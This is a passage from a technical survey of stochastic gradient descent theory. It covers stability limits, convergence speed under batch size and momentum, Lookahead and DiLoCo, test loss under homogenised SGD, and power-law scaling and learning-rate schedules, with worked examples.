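where Var is the variance of (x_i·v)², the curvature along v, across examples. The first term is the deterministic limit and the second comes from sampling. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) derives the same two-part form for a model with one parameter, where it is exact. In the earlier one-parameter model with squared features 2.6 and 0.5, it puts the stochastic edge at η = 0.88, compared with a deterministic edge of 1.29. For the dispersed kernel with random eigenvectors the bound is about 2.9, already below the 3.2 of the high-dimensional formula.

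Mulayoff and Michaeli also prove that η* never falls as the batch size rises, and they conclude that moderate batches bring SGD close to the deterministic edge. Whether a moderate batch is enough depends on the spectrum. The batch size their theorem requires is roughly proportional to tr(Θ)/λ_max when the feature vectors have similar lengths and random directions. For the dispersed kernel, this ratio is about 2, and η* reaches about 70% of its deterministic limit at a batch size of 5. With independent Gaussian features and P/D = 1.2, reaching 90% takes a batch of about 36% of the training set, or 36,000 examples out of 100,000.

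## Convergence speed, batch size and momentum

In an overparameterised model, any learning rate below the stochastic edge of stability eventually brings the expected loss to zero. How long this takes depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser.

### Two limits on speed

In the Volterra equation, the loss is the sum of a noise-free forcing term F and the accumulated effects of sampling noise. In the long run, F decays at the rate of its slowest eigenmode, which at small learning rates is multiplied by (1 − ηλ_min)² at each step. Noise can only add to the loss, so in the long run the loss can't fall faster than F. The second limit on convergence speed comes from the noise, which produces more noise in later steps.

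To find the second limit, suppose that F has become negligible and that each step multiplies the loss by a constant x. Substituting L(t) = xᵗ into the Volterra equation without F gives

Σ_s k(s) x^(−(s+1)) = 1,

and inserting the memory kernel k turns this into

(1/B − 1/D) Σ_α η²λ_α² / (x − (1 − ηλ_α)²) = 1.

The number Ξ = 1/x is the Malthusian exponent. The name comes from population theory, where the same equation gives the long-run growth rate of a population from the ages at which its members have offspring. The noise kernel norm K counts all the offspring, while Ξ also depends on how soon they arrive. Lee, Cheng and colleagues prove that the long-run factor per step is the larger of 1/Ξ and the factor for F. (Their equation for Ξ has the power s instead of s + 1, which makes little difference when Ξ is close to 1.)

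In the earlier example with D = 100, B = 20 and half the eigenvalues equal to 2 and half to 0.5, F shrinks to 0.9025 of its previous value at each step when η = 0.1. The equation gives x = 0.910, so noise slows training slightly. Raising the learning rate to 0.193 lowers x to its minimum of 0.864. At higher rates, the extra noise outweighs the faster progress, and x rises back to 1 at η = 0.296.

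### The critical step size

In any finite problem with B < D, 1/Ξ is larger than the factor for F, but the difference can be very small. When D is large, there may be so few eigenvalues near λ_min that the sum above stays below 1 for every x greater than (1 − ηλ_min)². The equation then has no solution in the limit, and F alone determines the convergence rate.

Paquette and colleagues calculate where this changes for small batches. As before, let g = ηD/B and measure time u in passes over the data. The critical step size is

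g* = 2 / average of λ²/(λ − λ_min),

where the average runs over the eigenvalues of Θ and λ_min is the smallest non-zero one. Below g*, the loss falls like e^(−2gλ_min u), apart from a power of u. Doubling the learning rate doubles the speed, and the noise raises the loss by a bounded factor without changing the rate. Above g*, the loss falls like e^(−2gλ*u), where λ* is smaller than λ_min and solves

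average of λ²/(λ − λ*) = 2/g.

As g rises further, λ* shrinks and reaches zero at the divergence threshold. If a fixed share of the eigenvalues equals λ_min, as in the two-group example, the average is infinite and g* is zero, so noise reduces the speed at every learning rate.

For independent Gaussian features with r = P/D, the formula becomes

g* = 2 / (√r (r − √r + 1)),

and the loss diverges at g = 2/r. At r = 1 the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and the exponential decay disappears. With noisy targets, the loss then falls only like 1/√u.

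The table compares the critical step size with the step size that gives the fastest long-run decay, both as fractions of the divergence threshold. A rate of 0.5 means that each pass multiplies the loss by e^(−0.5).

| P/D | Critical step | Best step | Rate at critical step | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.505 | 0.36 | 0.99 |

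Paquette and colleagues suggest that the critical step size predicts the best one well. This is true in the first two rows, but at P/D = 100 the best step size is 4.6 times larger than the critical one and nearly triples the convergence speed.

The learning rate with the fastest long-run decay can also be a poor choice for a run of limited length. At P/D = 1.2 it gives K = 0.992, so noise greatly inflates the loss before the decay takes over. The area under the loss curve is a better measure of a whole run. For small batches, the area under F is proportional to 1/g, and noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − K). Since K is proportional to g, the total area is proportional to 1/(K(1 − K)), which is smallest at K = 1/2 for every spectrum. At P/D = 1.2, halving the learning rate to reach K = 1/2 halves the long-run decay rate but makes the area about 30 times smaller.

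### Orthogonal examples

When all feature vectors are orthogonal and equally long, each step multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ηλ + η²λ²/β. Completing the square gives

1 − β + (ηλ − β)²/β.

The best learning rate is therefore ηλ = β = B/D, exactly half the divergence threshold, and the loss then falls by a factor of 1 − B/D per step. At this learning rate F would fall by (1 − B/D)², so for small batches noise cuts the speed roughly in half. The noise kernel norm is

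K = (1 − β)/(2 − β),

or 0.487 for B = 5 and D = 100, and it approaches 1/2 as the batch fraction shrinks. The last row of the table above is close to this case, because random vectors in a space of much higher dimension than their number are nearly orthogonal.

If each batch contains a fraction β of the data, one pass takes 1/β steps and multiplies the loss by (1 − β)^(1/β), which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for any small batch. With 1,000 examples, batches of 1 and 10 need about the same number of passes, so the larger batch needs about a tenth of the steps. This proportional reduction in steps continues up to the full dataset, since fitting one example does not help fit any other.

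### Where larger batches stop helping

If examples overlap, the saving ends earlier. For small batches, keeping K near 1/2 allows a learning rate of about B/tr(Θ), which grows in proportion to B. But the learning rate must also stay below 2/λ_max. The two limits meet at a batch size of order

tr(Θ)/λ_max.

Beyond a saturation point, increasing the batch size reduces the noise but barely reduces the number of steps, because the curvature of the largest mode limits the learning rate. Lee, Cheng and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Siyuan Ma, Raef Bassily and Mikhail Belkin with identifying this point for plain SGD. For Gaussian features with D = 100 and P = 120, the saturation point is a batch size of around 27 examples.

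### How momentum speeds up full-batch training

Momentum adds a fraction Δ of the previous parameter change to each new step:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η/B) JᵀP_t z_t + Δ(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

Without sampling noise, an eigenmode a then follows

a_{t+1} = (1 + Δ − ηλ) a_t − Δ a_{t−1}.

Solutions of the form xᵗ satisfy x² − (1 + Δ − ηλ)x + Δ = 0. If ηλ lies between (1 − √Δ)² and (1 + √Δ)², the two roots are complex with modulus √Δ. The mode then oscillates, and its amplitude shrinks by a factor of √Δ per step for every eigenvalue λ that meets this condition.

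In 1964 Boris Polyak chose the smallest Δ for which this range covers the whole spectrum. Let κ = λ_max/λ_min be the condition number. Polyak's choice, known as heavy-ball momentum, is

√Δ = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) and η = 4/(√λ_max + √λ_min)².

When κ is large, the loss then falls by a fraction of about 4/√κ per step, compared with 4/κ for the best gradient descent without momentum. For Gaussian features with P/D = 1.2, κ is about 482, and both Δ and η equal D/P = 0.833. The loss falls by about 17% per step, compared with 0.8% without momentum.

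### Momentum with mini-batches

The Volterra equation still holds with momentum, but F and the memory kernel change. Summing the kernel that Lee, Cheng and colleagues derive gives

K = (1/B − 1/D) Σ_α ηλ_α(1 + Δ) / ((1 − Δ)(2 + 2Δ − ηλ_α)).

At Δ = 0 this is the earlier formula for SGD. When every ηλ is small, K is close to that of plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − Δ), because momentum repeats each gradient in later steps with weights Δ, Δ² and so on, which multiplies the gradient's total effect by 1/(1 − Δ). Momentum therefore amplifies the noise as well as the progress.

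A rough calculation shows when momentum still helps. Write ε = 1 − √Δ and choose η so that ηλ_min = ε², which puts the slowest mode at the edge of the oscillating range. The loss then shrinks by a fraction of about 2ε per step, so ε should be as large as possible. The largest mode must stay inside the range, which requires ε to be at most about 2/√κ. Noise requires K < 1. With κ̄ for the average eigenvalue divided by λ_min, this means

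ε < 4β/((1 − β)κ̄).

For large batches the first condition is stricter, and training can reach the full-batch momentum rate, of order 1/√κ. For small batches the noise condition is stricter, and the rate is only of order β/κ̄, which plain SGD also achieves.

Lee, Cheng and colleagues call κ̄ the average condition number and κ̄/√κ the implicit conditioning ratio. They prove that suitable parameters attain both rates up to constant factors. They also prove that when the batch fraction is below both 1/2 and the implicit conditioning ratio, no learning rate and momentum that meet their convergence conditions can improve on the order β/κ̄. In that range, tuned momentum may still speed up convergence by a constant factor, but it does not give better scaling than plain SGD.

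Multiplying the implicit conditioning ratio by D gives a batch size of tr(Θ)/√(λ_max λ_min), which is √κ times the saturation batch size for plain SGD. Suppose one of 10,000 eigenvalues is 10,000 and the rest are 1. Then κ̄ is about 2, √κ is 100 and the implicit conditioning ratio is about 0.02. Up to constant factors, plain SGD stops benefiting from larger batches at about 2 examples, and SGD with momentum stops at about 200.

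The ratio gives a different answer for independent Gaussian features. If P > D, it equals P/(P − D), which is always above 1. Lee, Cheng and colleagues define large batches as those with β at least equal to the ratio, so by this definition even the full dataset is too small. The definition treats β/(1 − β) as if it were β, which is accurate only for small batch fractions. Keeping the factor 1 − β, as they do in the rate they give for Gaussian data, puts the crossover at

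β/(1 − β) = κ̄/√κ, or β = P/(2P − D).

This is 86% of the dataset for P/D = 1.2 and 57% for P/D = 4. The specific parameters for which acceleration is proved have less favourable constants, and for P/D = 1.2 their rate keeps improving until 97% of the dataset.

Their calculations with 2,000 examples and 1,000 parameters support the corrected formula. The ratio is 1 here, so the crossover should be at half the dataset. The computed rate matches the full-batch momentum rate at batch fractions of 0.85 and 0.7, and falls to the SGD rate at 0.25.

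Polyak's parameters can be dangerous even with very large batches. For Gaussian features with P > D, the sum for K simplifies to

K = (1/β − 1)(P + D)/(P − D).

With P/D = 1.2 and batches of 90 out of 100 examples, K is 1.22 and the expected loss diverges. Halving the learning rate at the same Δ lowers K to about 0.23 and restores convergence, but the slowest mode's contribution to F falls by only about 5% per step instead of 17%. Lowering Δ alone does not help, because Polyak's learning rate already puts the largest mode close to its stability limit, ηλ = 2(1 + Δ).

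### Lookahead

Lookahead is another way to balance progress against noise. It runs S steps of SGD on a copy of the parameters, then moves the original parameters a fraction ν of the way towards the result. This is plain SGD when ν = 1, while ν > 1 moves the original parameters past the point the copy reached.

If z̃ denotes the residuals after the S inner steps, the outer step gives

z ← (1 − ν)z + νz̃.

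Given the starting residuals z, the mean of z̃ is μ = (I − ηΘ)^S z. Let Σ be its second-moment matrix, which the SGD equations supply. Multiplying the new residuals by their transpose and averaging gives

[(1 − ν)z + νμ][(1 − ν)z + νμ]ᵀ + ν²(Σ − μμᵀ).

The first product describes Lookahead without noise, and the second term is the covariance that the inner steps create. In the high-dimensional limit, S steps of SGD multiply the vector p of normalised mode energies by (A + N)^S. Agarwala therefore obtains the recursion

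p ← {[(1 − ν)I + ν(I − ηΛ)^S]² + ν²[(A + N)^S − (I − ηΛ)^(2S)]} p.

When both learning rates are small, only their product νη matters. At larger values the two have different effects, and tuning them separately can help.

Agarwala proves that some ν > 1 gives faster long-run convergence than SGD at its best constant learning rate. The theorem requires S to be even, the eigenvalues of Θ to differ, and the largest eigenvalue of A + N at the best learning rate to be unique. The proof starts from optimally tuned SGD, raises ν slightly above 1 and lowers η to keep νη fixed. A small change in η has no first-order effect at the optimum, so only the effect of ν remains. It equals

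2[(1 − ηλ̄)^S − average of (1 − ηλ)^S],

where the average weights each eigenvalue by the squared entry of the slowest-decaying eigenvector of A + N, and λ̄ is the average eigenvalue with the same weights. For even S, the function (1 − ηλ)^S is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average exceeds its value at λ̄. The bracket is negative, and raising ν speeds up convergence. If all eigenvalues are equal, the bracket is zero and the argument gives no advantage.

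The theorem does not give the size of the gain, which can be tiny. In the two-group example, two steps of optimally tuned SGD multiply the loss by 0.747 in the long run, while Lookahead with S = 2, ν = 1.2 and η = 0.163 multiplies it by 0.745.

Agarwala found larger gains over a single cycle of inner and outer steps, where the best Lookahead settings improved the reduction in loss by 10–20%. The gains tended to be greatest with small batch fractions and long cycles. In one test with ten inner steps, 1% of the eigenvalues were 20 times as large as the rest, and the best ν was above 1. For some power-law spectra, however, the best ν for a single cycle was below 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about long-run convergence.

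### Several workers

DiLoCo is a method for training language models on groups of machines that communicate only occasionally. Agarwala studies a simple version, LA-DiLoCo, in which R workers start from the same parameters, each run S steps of SGD on their own random batches, and average their results before the outer step. Averaging divides the noise term in the Lookahead recursion by R, so adding workers always helps if each keeps the same batch size.

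The comparison changes if the total batch size is fixed, because each worker then has a smaller batch. Expanding (A + N)^S gives products that contain N once, twice and so on. A product with s factors of N contributes noise in proportion to

ν²η^(2s) R^(s−1)/B_totˢ,

where B_tot is the total batch size and the small correction 1/D is left out. Noise from a single step (s = 1) does not depend on R, since averaging exactly compensates for the smaller batches. But noise that later inner steps turn into further noise (s ≥ 2) grows with R. The workers cannot cancel each other's errors until the cycle ends, and by then those errors have already increased the noise. Agarwala proves that more workers slow convergence at fixed ν, η and total batch size when all eigenvalues are equal or nearly equal.

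To compensate, one can make the inner learning rate η proportional to 1/√R and the outer learning rate ν proportional to √R. With four workers instead of one, this halves η and doubles ν. The powers of R in the noise terms then cancel, and νη stays the same. The match is not exact, because the matrices in the expansion also depend on η.

In simulations with D = 3,200 and a total batch of 64, this rule kept the loss curves for different numbers of workers close together at small learning rates, but not at larger ones. Agarwala also trained a two-layer network on MNIST with ten inner steps per cycle. With unchanged learning rates, the spread between workers' parameters grew roughly in proportion to R. The scaling rule greatly reduced this growth and brought most of the loss curves together, though training became unstable with many workers.

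Practical versions of DiLoCo use momentum in both the inner and the outer optimiser. Agarwala analyses this combination only in the case without sampling noise. The outer momentum can speed up modes that converge slowly under the inner optimiser, but it can slow modes that already converge quickly. Nesterov momentum, which applies the momentum correction slightly ahead of the current step, largely avoids this slowdown if the outer learning rate is well chosen.

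### Momentum with sparse updates

In a language model, the parameters for a rare word receive a useful gradient only when that word appears in the batch. Everett and Paquette (2026) study this in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, using a linear model with d parameters per word and fresh examples at every step. Each example involves a given word with probability p, in which case it supplies Gaussian features. Otherwise it contributes no gradient for that word, but momentum keeps moving the word's parameters.

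Everett and Paquette multiply each new gradient by 1 − Δ before adding it to the momentum, so their learning rate equals η/(1 − Δ) in the notation used above. Call it h. For a single word, the mean squared error in the parameters stays bounded if h is below h_max, where

1/h_max = (d + 2 − p)/(2B) + (p/2)(1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ).

The first term comes from sampling noise and does not depend on momentum. The second comes from curvature, and momentum makes it smaller. Momentum can therefore raise the stability limit substantially only if the batch is large enough for curvature to matter.

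Below this limit, the behaviour depends on hp/(1 − Δ), the ratio of the time momentum retains a gradient to the time learning takes. If the ratio is much smaller than 1, momentum has no visible effect, and training follows SGD with learning rate h. Near 1/4, the error behaves like a critically damped spring, which returns to rest as fast as possible without oscillating. At much larger ratios, the error oscillates many times before the momentum fades, and it decays no faster than the momentum.

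For one word, tuned momentum is no faster than tuned SGD. But if the targets are noisy and the learning rate is constant, the error settles at a floor that depends almost entirely on h, and momentum can converge up to twice as fast as SGD when both use the learning rate that gives the same floor. The factor of two follows from the spring equation x″ + x′ + ω²x = 0, where ω² is the ratio above and time is measured in units of 1/(1 − Δ) steps. At ω² = 1/4 the solution decays like e^(−τ/2), apart from a linear factor, while SGD at the same learning rate decays like e^(−τ/4). Lowering the learning rate during training, called a learning-rate schedule, can also reduce the floor.

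Momentum has a larger benefit when many words share one learning rate. The most frequent word, with probability p_max, limits the learning rate, while the rarest, with probability p_min, determines how long training takes. Everett and Paquette define the critical batch size as the point where larger batches stop reducing the number of steps proportionally. For very unequal frequencies it is about

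- 4(d + 2)/p_max for SGD, and
- 4(d + 2)/√(p_max p_min) for tuned momentum.

With d = 64 and word frequencies ranging from 5% to 0.0005%, this is about 5,300 examples for SGD and 528,000 for momentum. Apart from the factor of 4, these are the dense model's saturation sizes, tr(Θ)/λ_max and tr(Θ)/√(λ_max λ_min), with word frequencies in place of eigenvalues. Unequal frequencies can thus make a problem ill-conditioned even if the features of every word are perfectly balanced.

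Everett and Paquette did exact calculations for a vocabulary with realistic frequencies. They chose learning rates that kept the loss floor at a thousandth of the initial loss, and they tuned Δ for speed.

| Batch size | h for SGD | h for momentum | Tuned Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 28 | 58 | 0.70 |
| 65,536 | 38 | 279 | 0.79 |

Momentum barely changes the usable learning rate at the smallest batch size, but makes it about seven times as high at the largest. A value of Δ tuned on small batches may therefore be far too low for large ones.

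Everett and Paquette found the same pattern in a non-linear model that predicts each word or word fragment from the previous one. They trained it on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 4,096 items. Tuned momentum was only slightly faster than SGD at small batch sizes, but it continued to benefit from larger batches after SGD had stopped improving.

In the linear model, sampling noise grows with the error, so it can make training diverge. Everett and Paquette also analyse logistic regression with a rare class, where the gradient noise comes almost entirely from the random labels and hardly depends on the error. This noise cannot make training diverge in the same way, but it still limits the useful learning rate because it raises the final error and makes the classifier underestimate the difference between the classes.

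## Test loss, fresh data and learning-rate schedules

The training loss measures errors on examples that SGD has used to fit the model. The test loss measures errors on new examples. Let x be the feature vector of a new example, and suppose that its target is x·θ* plus noise with mean zero and variance σ², where θ* holds the true parameters. With G = E[xxᵀ], the expected test loss of a linear model with parameters θ is

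R(θ) = σ²/2 + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀG(θ − θ*).

No model can remove the first term. The second term is the excess loss, which depends on the parameters and not only on the training residuals.

### Why the residuals are not enough

In an overparameterised model, different parameter vectors can give the same training residuals. Take one training example with features (1, 0) and target 1. The parameter vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) both fit it exactly, but for a new example with features (1, 1) they predict 1 and 6. SGD cannot correct the second coordinate, because every step is a multiple of (1, 0).

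The training and test losses also weight parameter errors differently. Let H = JᵀJ/D be the Hessian of the training loss. If the targets are noise-free, an error of size e along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ adds λe²/2 to the training loss. If G is the identity, the same error adds e²/2 to the test loss, whatever λ is. Under these conditions, an error in a mode with λ = 0.009 adds only 0.9% as much to the training loss as to the test loss.

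In the earlier example with Gaussian features, D = 100 and P = 120, SGD below the stochastic edge and full-batch descent both reach zero training loss. If they start from the same parameters, they also end at the same parameters, because both add only linear combinations of the rows of J to the parameters, and only one zero-loss solution can be reached that way. If the initial error points in a random direction, on average a sixth of its squared length lies in the 20 directions that training never changes. Fitting the noise in the targets adds another 100/19 × σ² to the squared parameter error on average. This raises the test loss by 2.6σ², about five times the unavoidable σ²/2.

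### Homogenised SGD

The deterministic theory can be extended to the test loss with a stochastic differential equation in parameter space. Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*, study this equation, which they call homogenised SGD. With g = ηD/B and time u in passes over the data, it reads

dX = −g∇L(X) du + g √(2L(X)H/D) dW,

where X stands for the parameters and W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk.

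The first term is gradient flow, and the second approximates sampling noise. The gradient on example i is z_i x_i, so the exact noise covariance contains the average of z_i² x_i x_iᵀ over the training set. Homogenised SGD replaces this with the product of the averages of z_i² and x_i x_iᵀ, which is 2L × H. The strength of the noise then depends only on the current training loss, not on which examples have large errors. The learning rate g does not need to be small.

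The parameters X do not stay close to those of SGD, since the two processes use separate random draws. What agrees in high dimensions is any well-behaved quadratic function of the parameters, including both losses. The test loss follows

R(u) = R_flow(u) + ∫₀ᵘ (g²/D) tr(GH e^(−2gH(u−v))) L(v) dv,

where R_flow is the test loss of gradient flow. To use the formula, first solve the Volterra equation for the training loss L and then insert the result in the integral. Past training errors create noise in the parameters, and G determines how much that noise affects new predictions. With H in place of G and the training loss in place of R, the formula becomes the Volterra equation itself.

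The proof does not require the data to be orthogonally invariant. Its conditions concern the resolvent of the eNTK, the matrix (cI − Θ)⁻¹, for complex numbers c on a curve around the eigenvalues. For some positive exponent a:

- every off-diagonal entry of the resolvent is at most D^(−a);
- every diagonal entry lies within D^(−a) of their average;
- the resolvent times the target vector, scaled to a length of order 1, has no entry above D^(−a).

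These conditions are a weak form of delocalisation. By Cauchy's integral formula, a smooth function of Θ is a weighted sum of resolvents along the curve. The second condition therefore makes the diagonal entries of every such function nearly equal, including those of Θ²(I − ηΘ)^(2τ), which measures how strongly noise from each example affects the later loss. The third condition rules out targets concentrated on a few examples. Similar conditions apply to the starting point and to G.

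Paquette and colleagues prove that the resolvent conditions hold with high probability when the examples are independent, their features are mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails, and no direction carries too much of the variance. D and P need not be proportional, and the learning rate may change during training. Both losses of a single run then stay close to the deterministic curves over any fixed number of passes.

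In one test, a linear model was trained on 4,000 MNIST images that had been passed through a layer of 2,000 random features. The training and test losses in single runs matched the predictions at several learning rates. On Gaussian data, the test loss varied more between runs than the training loss, even in large problems.

### Regularisation or conditioning

In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022) prove that the noise of SGD does not improve predictions on new data in high-dimensional linear regression. Many papers suggest that it does improve them in general, an effect known as implicit regularisation. The integral in the formula for R is never negative, so at equal training time SGD's test loss is at least as high as gradient flow's, and SGD overfits if gradient flow does. Jensen's inequality gives the same result more directly,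 because the mean of the SGD parameters follows gradient flow and the test loss is convex. The argument holds even if the new data come from a different distribution.

The cost of the noise is often small. With a penalty δ|θ|²/2 added to the loss and a constant learning rate below the stochastic edge, the difference in test loss between SGD and gradient flow approaches

(g/2D) L∞ tr(GH(H + δI)⁻¹),

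where L∞ is the limit of the training loss, without the penalty. The difference vanishes if the model fits its targets exactly, or if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough for its sum to diverge.

For example, with 1,000 examples, 500 independent Gaussian features, no penalty and g = 0.4, the noise kernel norm K is 0.1. The least-squares solution has an excess test loss of about 0.5σ² because it partly fits the noise in the targets. SGD adds only 0.028σ² to this.

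SGD can still be much faster than full-batch training, an effect the paper calls implicit conditioning. At K = 1/2, the implicit conditioning ratio κ̄/√κ is roughly the number of passes SGD needs for each pass of full-batch momentum. In the earlier example with one dominant eigenvalue, the ratio is 0.02, so SGD needs about a fiftieth as many passes. For Gaussian features with P/D = 1.2, the ratio is 6, so full-batch momentum is faster.

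Paquette and colleagues computed the ratio for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M (millions of generated images in the style of CIFAR-10) and found that natural data tend to favour SGD. In an experiment with a limited budget, SGD can therefore reach a lower test loss only because it has made more progress. The result does not establish whether noise regularises non-convex problems such as training deep networks.

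### Fresh examples at every step

Unlike multi-pass SGD, which reuses a fixed training set, one-pass SGD draws new examples at every step, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss. The covariance G replaces H throughout, and the sampling factor 1/B − 1/D becomes 1/B.

Multi-pass and one-pass SGD behave alike at first. In single runs with 2,000 Gaussian features and between 2,000 and 24,000 training examples, Paquette and colleagues found that larger training sets raised the training loss and lowered the test loss, bringing both closer to the one-pass curves. The two methods separate later in training. The test loss of multi-pass SGD can fall and then rise as the model fits the noise in targets it reuses, whereas one-pass SGD uses each example only once. The deterministic equations predict when this separation becomes large.

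One-pass SGD has an especially simple solution if the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The lecture notes *Convex Quadratics IV* derive it for B = 1 and a learning rate of γ/P. (This γ is unrelated to the noise factor of earlier sections.) Let v = θ − θ* be the parameter error, ε the noise in the new target and r = v·x − ε the new residual. A step changes v to v − (γ/P)rx, so |v|²/2 changes by

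−(γ/P) r(v·x) + (γ²/2P²) r²|x|².

The average of r(v·x) is |v|². For Gaussian features, the average of r²|x|² is (P + 2)|v|² + Pσ². Write L for the test loss (σ² + |v|²)/2 and L* = σ²/2 for its minimum. The expected change per step is then

(1/P)[−2γ(L − L*) + γ²L] + (2γ²/P²)(L − L*).

The last term is negligible for large P. If t is the number of steps divided by P, the loss follows a curve ψ(t) with

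dψ/dt = −2γ(ψ − L*) + γ²ψ.

The first term is the progress of gradient descent and the second is the noise. Setting the sum to zero gives the final loss,

ψ∞ = σ²/(2 − γ),

so the excess loss ends at γσ²/(2(2 − γ)). The curve approaches this noise floor at the rate γ(2 − γ), which is fastest at γ = 1, and it diverges for γ > 2. In terms of the noise kernel norm, K = γ/2 and ψ∞ = L*/(1 − K), the same formula as for a multi-pass model that cannot fit its targets.

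The floor exists because each new target contains new noise. Even at θ = θ*, the residuals have variance σ², so SGD updates move the parameters away from θ*. In multi-pass training, the noise in each target is fixed, so an overparameterised model can fit it and the sampling noise fades. But the fitted noise remains in the parameters and raises the test loss, as in the example with 100 training examples.

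A smaller γ lowers the floor but slows the approach to it, so it is best to change γ during training. Minimising the right-hand side of the equation at every moment gives γ = (ψ − L*)/ψ, which is close to 1 while the error is large compared with the noise and falls roughly as 1/t near the end. The table compares the results at t = 20 for σ = 0.1 and an initial excess loss of 0.5, the values used in the notes' simulations.

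| Learning rate γ | Excess loss at t = 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0114 |
| 0.24 throughout (best constant) | 0.00079 |
| falling from 0.99 to 0.07 (best schedule) | 0.00039 |

With correlated features a single equation no longer suffices. The rate at which the loss falls depends on vᵀG²v, whose own rate of change depends on vᵀG³v, and so on. (The notes state the first of these rates without its noise term, γ²L tr(G²)/P, which is equally large and appears in their later equations.) The solution again needs one equation per eigenmode. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026), the expected squared parameter error c_k along eigenvector k of G follows

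c_k ← [(1 − ηλ_k)² + η²λ_k²/B] c_k + (η²λ_k/B)(Σ_l λ_l c_l + σ²).

This is exact for Gaussian features, even in small problems, and allows η and B to change at every step.

### How power-law spectra give power-law curves

In large neural networks, the loss often falls as a power of the training time, the amount of data or the number of parameters. Researchers call these relations scaling laws. Each eigenmode of a linear model decays exponentially, but a sum over many modes can follow a power law.

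Suppose that λ_k = k^(−b) and that mode k initially contributes k^(−a) to the loss, with a and b above 1. Let τ be the accumulated learning rate, the sum of η over all steps so far. Without noise, the contribution of mode k shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2λ_kτ). Training has removed most of the error in modes with λ_k well above 1/τ, which are those with k below about τ^(1/b), and has hardly changed the rest. The remaining loss is therefore about

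Σ k^(−a) over k > τ^(1/b), which is proportional to τ^(−(a−1)/b).

For a = b = 2, the full sum is 0.063 at τ = 100 and 0.0063 at τ = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in τ cuts the loss tenfold. A model with only M modes follows the power law until τ reaches about M^b. After that, the loss stays near M^(−(a−1)), which is the error from the modes it lacks.

Noise enters mode k in proportion to λ_k² and then decays like e^(−2λ_kτ). A similar sum over modes gives a total effect that falls like τ^(−(2−1/b)).

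Power laws for the individual modes are neither necessary nor sufficient for this result. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that the result depends only on the total initial loss in modes with eigenvalues below 1/τ, which must follow a power law. If both the eigenvalues and the initial losses fall exponentially with k, the loss curve still follows a power law. If the eigenvalues follow a power law but the target lies almost entirely in the first few modes, the noise-free loss falls faster than any power of τ. In a simulation of that case, the SGD loss first dropped quickly and then followed τ^(−3/4), the rate at which the noise faded.

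### Functional scaling laws

Ordinary scaling laws give the loss at the end of training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the whole curve under any schedule with a small enough learning rate. In the notation used here, the excess loss of one-pass SGD is, up to constant factors,

M^(−(a−1)) + e(τ) + ∫₀^τ m(τ − v) [e(v) + σ²] (η/B) dv,

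with e(τ) = (1 + τ)^(−(a−1)/b) and m(τ) = (1 + τ)^(−(2−1/b)).

The formula holds until τ reaches about M^b, and for longer in some cases. It follows from the Volterra equation because, with power-law spectra and small learning rates, the further noise caused by earlier noise changes the result only by a constant factor.

The accumulated learning rate τ replaces the number of steps as the measure of time. Two runs with the same τ have made the same noise-free progress e(τ), regardless of how many steps they took. Each step adds noise proportional to η²/B and advances τ by η, so the noise per unit of τ is proportional to η/B. The function m, which the paper calls the forgetting kernel, describes how this noise fades. For b = 2, noise added 99 units of τ ago has a thousandth of its original effect.

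This explains why lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the loss. A high rate early on increases τ quickly, and most of the noise it creates has time to fade. Noise from the last steps doesn't have time to fade, so those steps should add little of it. Lowering the rate too early leaves τ too small for the model to learn the slow modes and for old noise to fade.

At a constant rate, the last term settles at a floor proportional to σ²η/B, so halving η or doubling B halves the floor.

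### The best schedule

Bordelon and Mori search for the learning-rate schedule that gives the lowest loss after n steps. They use their exact recursion to solve the problem numerically and a continuous-time approximation to derive formulas. With noisy targets and a fixed batch size, the best schedule depends on whether a or b is larger.

If a > b, which they call the easy phase, the best learning rate falls throughout the run in proportion to

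n^(b/a − 1) (1 − t/n)^(2b−1),

where t is the current step. Longer runs need a lower starting rate. If a < b, the hard phase, the slow modes take so long to learn that the rate should stay at its stability limit for most of the run and fall only near the end. The share of the run spent on this final decay shrinks like n^(−(b−a)/(2b−1)).

The excess loss falls as a power of n, and the table gives the exponents for two cases that Bordelon and Mori confirmed numerically.

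| | Best constant rate | Best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: a = 3.5, b = 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Hard: a = 3.5, b = 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the hard case, a run ten times as long cuts the excess loss by a factor of 2.2 with the best constant learning rate and 3.2 with the best schedule. Any decay schedule that falls fast enough at the end gives the same exponent, if the starting rate scales correctly with n.

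The hard-phase solution resembles warmup-stable-decay (WSD), a schedule developers use to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V3. In WSD, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant, then falls over roughly the last 10–20% of training. Li and colleagues had already found that WSD achieves the exponents in the right-hand column, apart from logarithmic factors in the easy phase. Purely exponential decay performs slightly worse because it spends less of the run at a high rate and so accumulates a smaller τ.

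Since the noise depends on η/B, raising the batch size can replace lowering the learning rate. In the easy phase, growing the batch at the maximum learning rate reaches the same loss with the same amount of data as lowering the learning rate, but in fewer steps. Bordelon and Mori also optimised momentum numerically and found that changing it during training improves the exponent in the hard phase, though they have no formula for the improvement.

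### Tests on neural networks

The kernels of real networks change during training, so these results need not hold for real networks. Four papers test whether the same patterns appear there.

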